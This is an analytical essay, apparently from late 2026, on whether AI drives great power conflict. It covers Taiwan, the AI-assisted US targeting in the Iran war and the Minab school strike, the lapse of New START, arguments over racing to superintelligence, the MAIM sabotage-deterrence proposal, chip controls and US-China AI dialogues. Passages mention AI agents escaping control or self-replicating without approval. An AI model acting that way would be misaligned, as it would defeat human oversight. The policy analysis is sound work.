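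China was still putting military pressure on Taiwan in late 2026. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 flights by Chinese military aircraft around the island in November. That was the most in any month of 2026, but 27% fewer than in November 2025 and 30% fewer than in November 2024. Chinese warships averaged nearly eight a day, also a high for the year. Taiwan's defence minister said a carrier group had practised keeping other forces out of the western Pacific.

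The autumn activity caused alarm, but China announced no named exercise in November. In *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, Yang (2026) thinks several operations probably overlapped. The pressure seemed to follow the political calendar. Connell found that flights fell to about four a day in the week of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and to none on November 28, when Taiwan held local elections. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the ruling party, which Beijing considers separatist, made large gains but failed to unseat its rivals in key cities. Beijing apparently still prefers pressure it can reduce at will, and so far that restraint and the prospect of American intervention have kept the dispute short of war.

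Some people call Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield" because so many countries would suffer if a war stopped production. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the shield could become a trap for the United States.

Taiwan's chip factories give China little reason to invade, since they depend on foreign machines and materials and would probably stop working in a war. They give the United States a stronger reason to defend the island. American export controls may also have made the factories less of a deterrent, because China has less to lose from a halt in production if it can't buy the best chips anyway. AI didn't create the dispute, but it could affect whether the United States joins a war over Taiwan and so turns it into a great power war.

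### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, after decades of conflict over its nuclear programme and its power in the region. AI was more prominent in this war than in any of the others. Maven, which is built on Palantir software, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 within a month, or more than 400 a day. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government acknowledged in court that its forces had also used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company.

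The speed didn't bring victory. In June Trump announced an end to the war. *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (Turse, 2026) described the terms as a return to the status quo, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear deal. By late November the strait was effectively under blockade, and Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither Russia nor China went to war for it. Trump met both countries' leaders in Shenzhen while the confrontation continued. The main pressure on Washington to stop seems to have come from problems the war caused at home. O'Connor reports that even Trump and his vice president accepted that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm defeats.

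AI may have contributed to the decision to attack by making a quick victory seem likely. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. That would fit the theory that misjudgement causes wars. But governments have made the same mistake before. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes the campaign as one of a long series of failed attempts to win by bombing.

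### What happened at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Yeung (2026) in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

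The missiles were almost certainly American. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early military finding of a "targeting error", and in May the American commander in the region said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

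The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A State Department official told CNN that the administration didn't consider the report credible. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. Yeung's sources blame outdated intelligence. Both accounts could be right if planners chose the building without knowing it was a school.

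AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the unpublished review, in which officials blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline mentions only the last of these causes. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that an analyst had warned about the data but nobody acted on the warning.

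Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike on a school in Iran, Outlook India reported in September. Claude, Anthropic's model, was part of the targeting platform at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). In October a Palantir executive said the Pentagon had since replaced Anthropic's AI without affecting operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

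Human approval may be a weak check at this pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at once and may have prepared some targets long before. The Pentagon had also given up some other safeguards. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme for limiting civilian deaths. After the strike, American commanders in the region tightened their procedures and expanded their use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The AI checks might help if the software has newer data than the planners.

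A similar mistake could start a crisis between great powers. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps. The attack set off furious protests in China but didn't lead to war. The danger predates AI, but an army that uses AI to strike ten times as many targets with the same error rate will make ten times as many such mistakes.

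### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

Putin offered to keep observing the limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, but Trump refused, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. By August a source had told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

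In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association called this useful but far from enough, because the five long-established nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without concrete results. There were still no negotiations on limits. The obstacles were the war in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal and American doubts about a two-sided deal, and AI doesn't figure in any of these accounts.

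### Sorting the cases

| Case | Main dispute | How close to war between great or nuclear powers | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Ukraine's independence and alliances | Serious nuclear threats in 2022; NATO stayed out | Means of fighting |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Kashmir and militant attacks | Four days of fighting between nuclear powers | Minor means of fighting |
| India and China | Location of the border | Deadly brawls, well below the threshold for war | Neither |
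| Taiwan | Sovereignty | Regular military pressure, no battle | Neither so far; chips could help draw in the United States |
| Iran | Nuclear programme and regional power | No great power fought for Iran | Means of fighting; perhaps a source of overconfidence |
| End of New START | Whether to extend limits without China | A lost restraint, not a crisis | Neither |

AI wasn't the main cause of any of these five crises. This counts against the claim that the danger of great power conflict already comes mainly from AI, but it's weak evidence about the future. Even if AI were the main cause of a third of all such crises, a random sample of five would include none of them about 13% of the time, and these five weren't chosen at random.

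None of these cases tests the theory of preventive war over AI. As far as anyone knows, no government acted on a belief that a rival's AI was about to give it a decisive lead, so these cases provide little evidence about what would happen if one did.

### What an AI-centred cause would miss

Russia would be the most serious omission. It isn't a leading competitor in AI, so people studying the race between the United States and China have little reason to learn about it. Yet Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and its threats in 2022 probably created the most dangerous moment in any of these cases. Work on AI in warning systems or nuclear command would cover part of the problem, but not how Putin might react to losing Crimea or how to replace New START.

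The evidence from India is more mixed. A war with Pakistan wouldn't count as a great power war even under the older definition, so it would be unfair to blame the turn towards AI for neglecting Kashmir. A war between India and China would count, and a cause centred on AI could easily neglect their border. Only the smallest of the Founders Pledge fund's 2025 dialogue grants, for backchannels between nuclear-armed states, could obviously have covered India.

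## When keeping an AI lead and avoiding war conflict

Centring the cause on AI has led to the neglect of Russia and India, and has left its supporters disagreeing about what they want from the United States. People who want to prevent a great power war usually hope that the United States and China will fear each other less. Many people who worry about AI want the United States, or a group of democracies, to stay far enough ahead to build it carefully. Staying ahead may involve measures that frighten China, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

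### The case for a healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 292 troops and killed at least 20,000 Iraqis. He feared that if China won the race, its leaders could impose their will on other countries and make their own rule permanent.

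He also thought a lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead of its rival could pause for six months to check that it can control its systems, while a two-month lead would leave no time to fix anything. He didn't expect a treaty to provide that time. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argued, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. In AI, a country that cheated its way to a lead of a few months might gain everything. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he thought, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

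Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar the same year and called it an "entente". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian states access to AI's economic benefits in exchange for democratic reform, and states that refused would face a superior military. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea in "The AGI Entente Delusion", arguing that nobody can win a race to build something that can't be controlled. The EA Forum lists his essay under "great power conflict", although it is mainly about AI.

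The deal Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China faces the commitment problem, because the United States would make its promise just as it was becoming strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and thought there was a real chance that the race would end amid a world war. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan depends on a government willing to use its lead to improve safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

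The lead may also be too short. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judged in 2025 that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart, which by Aschenbrenner's account leaves little or no margin. And a company that used some of the national lead to pause could fall behind an American competitor.

### Why the same assumptions argue against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would have good reason to attack before the United States finished building it. They see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard with such a large project. Or China might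 not attack because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force. Winning could also endanger democracy in the United States, because the few people controlling a system that can overpower China could probably use it to overpower Congress and the courts too.

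In their example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think that if they wait, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they build it. The two risks would be equal if the chance of China building it were 10%, which is a question of fact. They would also be equal if the chance stayed at 20% but the leaders thought China could control its system and considered Chinese dominance half as bad as losing control, which is mostly a question of values.

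A government's choice between racing and restraint also depends on how much it trusts the other side to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's model, each government gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means p is above 1/9. This threshold is low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, each government would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

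The argument works only against people who share its assumptions. Someone who wants the United States to keep a general advantage in technology without rushing to build superintelligence can accept all of it and still hold that view.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that rival states stop each other from trying to become the only country with superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a defence contractor. Two months earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions are compatible if winning means putting AI to use faster than China does.

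"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start covertly, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Countries that expected this would have less reason to attempt such a project. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

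One critique was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to it and several others in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

| Critics | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford and Delaney | Governments may lack the foresight to act, and no country may gain a decisive lead | Spies and military hackers already target rivals' technology, and most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion |
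| David Abecassis | A recursion could take days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond | Most projections say months or years, and inspections could support earlier tripwires |
| Rehman and colleagues | Threats may not deter, because giving up a programme costs about as much as having it sabotaged | Threats can still slow a project, make it costlier and push it towards safer methods |
| Jason Ross Arnold | Rivals can't see each other's progress clearly, and AI may improve suddenly | This is true of any race to superintelligence |

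The last reply is partly right, since governments would be tempted to sabotage a dangerous rival even if nobody had written a paper about it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says the argument starts from a forecast that countries will fear for their survival and act. But the advice could be bad even if that forecast is right, because a government that announces tripwires may feel obliged to act on them despite poor intelligence.

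The two aims are harder to reconcile on security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories locked down as soon as possible so that China and North Korea couldn't steal from them. A laboratory can stay open to sabotage by guarding its models more closely than its power supply, but many defences against theft also prevent sabotage.

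Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The war that began five months later did not produce a nuclear deal, and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Some of the RAND critics would rather make countries better able to cope with a rival's success. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience and draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that the country that handles accidents and misuse best may gain most from AI in the long run. These approaches don't require any country to attack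 another, but they would help little if superintelligence really did let one country disarm all the others.

### Whether China is racing

The risk to the United States of holding back depends on what China is trying to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that China wasn't racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its leaders hadn't made AGI a national goal, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

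Evidence from 2026 also mostly suggests that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article that draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The plan aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't commit the country to any of them. The government has not moved to pool its computing power, which a large state project would require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

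Published plans are weak evidence about secret programmes, although a very large computing project would be hard to hide. A slow start is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would compete hard once its leaders had "woken up" to AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a barely controlled AI race between two superpowers. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right, because the two countries can compete over chips, exports and weapons without both trying to build superintelligence.

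Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh now says that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of them have profited from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

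This is good evidence that the story is useful to companies, but weaker evidence that it is false, since a claim can help a company and still be true. There is also little evidence that race talk has changed Chinese policy. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a warning from a group of essayists that the framing could become self-fulfilling. Transformer gives one example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening of the new American AI plan, which declared a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

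### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are the clearest practical case of the conflict between keeping an AI lead and calming relations with China. In October 2022 the Biden administration severely restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy partly to a fear that China would gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first. Transformer names the research institutes CSET and RAND among those that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Coefficient Giving, effective altruism's largest donor, funded both and is also the main funder of Transformer, which has criticized the race story behind the controls.

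The Trump administration has loosened the controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that strict controls make sense if winning the AI race means military supremacy, but that it could also mean economic supremacy.

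The safety argument for controls is that fewer chips should slow Chinese AI, which should lengthen the American lead and so give American developers time to be careful. The first step has some support. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories have no good reason to bet everything on ever-larger models. If so, the controls may be one reason China isn't racing, and their critics can't assume that it would have held back anyway.

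Other evidence suggests the effect is limited or temporary. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) judged Huawei's Ascend 910C chip comparable to the best American ones. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. Even Aschenbrenner, who praised the controls, expected China to be able to make or buy enough chips within a few years, and thought stolen algorithms could help it catch up. None of these sources estimates how many months the controls have added to the American lead, or offers evidence that anyone has used that time to make AI safer.

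There is reasonable evidence that the controls have damaged relations. The Wire China reports that American experts believe the controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. In August 2025, UTS reported that Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged capability of its chips, which Nvidia denied. UTS predicted that China would push harder for self-sufficiency.

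The link to Taiwan is more speculative. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. That could happen, but the dispute over the island is much older than the controls. It is also hard to tell what effect loosening them has had, because trade, summits and Taiwanese politics were changing at the same time.

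Supporters of the export controls can therefore show that limited access to chips constrains Chinese developers, and opponents can show that the controls cause resentment. Neither side has much evidence for the claim it cares about most, which for supporters is that the controls make AI safer and for opponents is that they make war more likely.

### Two complaints about what gets left out

Much of this debate takes America's commitments in Asia for granted. Advocates of a restrained foreign policy want the United States to rely less on military power and have fewer commitments to fight abroad. When Clare announced his profile of great power war in 2023, a reader asked 80,000 Hours to promote the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for this approach. He noted that the 80,000 Hours job board already listed CSIS and RAND, which he considered more interventionist, and worried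 about money from arms manufacturers. Clare replied that Quincy could be inflammatory and dogmatic, and that he couldn't tell whether its work did more good than harm. He wouldn't have recommended listing it at the time.

One decision about a job board doesn't prove a systematic bias, and Clare's doubts were reasonable. But he was just as unsure which policies prevent war in general, so his doubts could apply equally to the think tanks already on the list. If newcomers mostly learn foreign policy at institutions that favour a strong American military presence, they may come to see an AI lead as the natural way to keep the peace.

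Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution made nearly the opposite complaint in December 2025. In *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, he wrote that American strategists were so focused on war with China or Russia that they were overlooking other existential threats, above all the chance that bad actors would turn AI and modern biology into weapons.

The two complaints are about different groups. Great power rivalry can draw attention away from AI safety in Washington, while effective altruists have lost much of their interest in ordinary diplomacy because of AI. O'Hanlon doesn't want anyone to work less on preventing war. He puts territorial disputes ahead of AI on his agenda because the great powers can't fully cooperate on AI safety while they are preparing to use AI against each other. He suggests a security arrangement that would protect Ukraine without bringing it into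 NATO, and discusses a commonwealth that would permanently preserve Taiwan's autonomy.

He admits that none of this will be quick or easy. If superintelligence is only a few years away, waiting for Taiwan's status to be settled would be a mistake. But his reasoning supports working on both problems at once, and it gives people who care only about AI a reason to fund diplomacy that doesn't address AI.

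### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements could narrow with more evidence on how far export controls slow Chinese AI, how well data centres can withstand sabotage, and whether China is gathering the computing power for a national project. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people often treat separate claims about a race as a package. Many advocates of racing, for instance, predict that China would race whatever the United States did, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against treating this as certain.

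Evidence alone can't determine how much risk of extinction is worth taking to avoid domination by a foreign dictatorship. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with him should let China win the AI race rather than run even a modest risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner, who believed the survival of freedom was at stake, would presumably accept more risk.

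Longtermism doesn't settle which goal should come first, because an inescapable dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe just as extinction does. A longtermist has to judge how permanent Chinese dominance would be and how much better American dominance would be. *China won't win the AI race* questions whether a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. People who care mostly about those alive today may reach a different answer, since they have more reason to fear a war over Taiwan in the next ten years than a bad government a thousand years from now.

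## What diplomacy on AI and on other subjects produced

People who disagree about whether the United States should try to stay ahead in AI can agree that it should talk to China. Experts from the two countries have discussed AI since 2019, and officials since 2024. Other talks have dealt with nuclear weapons and military accidents. Peace work may have gained from the merger if talks on AI help diplomats raise subjects they otherwise couldn't discuss, but it has lost if those talks use up the time and goodwill available for other subjects.

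### How an unofficial meeting could change policy

Talks among professors and retired officials can affect a government only if they reach somebody with power. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes how this usually happens, drawing on history and on interviews with organisers, participants and officials. An organiser invites people who understand their own government's thinking and whom its officials will listen to. Chinese participants often read out statements that follow the Party line in the formal sessions, but tend to speak more freely over dinner or at the bar. This is one reason organisers prefer to meet in person and pay for good hotels. Afterwards, both delegations brief their officials, who compare what they hear with other intelligence and may change their view of the rival or adopt an idea from the talks.

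Participants in such talks expect the other side to report back. An American who took part in talks on AI and biology told the news site DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was probably collecting information on the American team. The participant didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive sooner. Visitors also learn something about how seriously the other government takes AI safety if its delegation ignores its own eminent scientist in the field.

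Members of a dialogue can work out technical details that diplomats don't have time for, or suggest an idea so that no official risks embarrassment by proposing it. They can keep meeting after an election brings in a president who dislikes official talks, and in a crisis they already know how to reach each other. Founders Pledge thinks the best argument for dialogues is that they can bring a neglected danger to the attention of several governments at once, including China's, which foreign donors have few other ways to influence.

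Dialogues can also spread false information. A participant who exaggerates a country's weapons may speed up the arms race that the organisers hoped to slow. Badly run talks can interfere with official ones. One interviewee said that Chinese intelligence officers had packed some dialogues.

There is little statistical evidence that dialogues work. The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Founders Pledge gives this finding little weight because disputes that attract several kinds of talks may differ from the rest, for example by being easier to settle.

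### The missile treaty of 1972

The best-known success of unofficial diplomacy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In the 1960s some American scientists worried that if one side built defences against nuclear missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through them. They also worried that defences would give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a weakened counterattack would be easier to stop than a full-scale attack.

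The Americans put this argument to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear weapons that began in 1957, and at smaller gatherings that grew out of them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Several of the Soviet scientists had connections to the country's leaders. In 1972 the two governments agreed to defend no more than two sites each.

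The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who traced this history, believes the scientists were decisive. There is good evidence that they changed one another's minds, but very little record of what they told Soviet leaders. Those leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success, and they may have decided that missile defences wouldn't work. American officials were also making the scientists' strategic argument to them directly. If the leaders already thought the defences were useless, they would probably have signed without Pugwash.

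The treaty improved relations and prepared the way for later agreements, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly. More than fifty years later, the success of this standard example remains plausible but unproven. The case suggests that dialogues help most when participants can reach leaders who are already inclined to agree.

The same scientists may also have helped with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Soviet negotiators objected to foreign inspectors, so Pugwash participants suggested sealed instruments that could tell an earthquake from a secret nuclear test. The final treaty didn't include them, but two senior American officials credited the idea with getting the negotiations moving.

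### Unofficial talks on AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Much of its work has been on what each side means by terms such as "autonomy". Without shared definitions, two governments could sign a ban on "autonomous weapons" and each keep building weapons the other thought it had given up. In 2018 China told the United Nations that it wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon somebody could switch off wouldn't count.

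INHR partners with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association for its talks on AI and biology, so at least some of these talks involve an institution that already worked on arms control. A former American official who took part told DefenseScoop that he and a retired general could pass on what they learned to old colleagues over a beer.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists, most of whom had no earlier experience in diplomacy. In March 2024 Western and Chinese participants met in Beijing and proposed limits that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Founders Pledge thinks joint statements like this may ease the fear that one country is trying to trick the other into slowing down.

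These talks produced definitions, statements and acquaintances. All three could help official negotiators, but only if official negotiations took place.

### Geneva, and a sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round of talks.

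Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment. It includes no means of checking compliance and does not define human control, so a president with three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would arguably satisfy it.

The evidence that unofficial talks led to the statement is circumstantial. Experts had spent five years discussing military AI with people who could brief both governments, and the leaders then agreed to a statement on the same subject. Founders Pledge says only that the shared vocabulary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue "may influence" official talks. No negotiator seems to have said publicly that the wording, or the willingness to accept it, came from a dialogue.

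Another, simpler explanation is that the idea was already on the official agenda and required little of China. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Beijing had no known plan to let a machine launch its missiles.

The timing is better evidence that AI gave the two countries a way to address nuclear weapons. China held one round of official nuclear arms control talks with the Biden administration in November 2023, then suspended the talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons, perhaps because it came under the heading of AI. But the sentence didn't require him to discuss China's arsenal, which he had refused to do.

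### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to a new round of safety talks. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the talks partly because the United States could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That argument may persuade people who care more about winning than about cooperating, though China can presumably learn just as much.

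On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, and China didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two men are their countries' main trade negotiators, and Chinese state media described the AI discussions as part of the trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent hoped for a common understanding of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control (星島日報, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026).

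Xi then came to Washington. On September 24, hours before they met, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. According to China's official account of the meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump told Xi that the two countries should maintain their dialogue on AI and cooperate more. Xi said they could exchange views on risks and benefits and work together to prevent misuse.

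The White House published its own list of results late the following night. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Neither government accepted a binding limit on AI.

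Trump and Xi also made progress outside AI, agreeing to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Whether the November round took place

On November 10 Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

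Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

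It is also less firmly established. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions, the incident channel or the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may be another name for what Bessent described.

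The leaders talked about AI before the deadline, but there is no public sign that officials held a separate round of the dialogue, tested the channel or exchanged testing methods. The officials may have met privately, or Washington may count the summit as the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even if China confirms Bessent's account, human involvement is a modest safeguard, and it apparently didn't prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

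### Calls that nobody answers

The new incident channel will have to work better than the older links between the two countries. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach somebody in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

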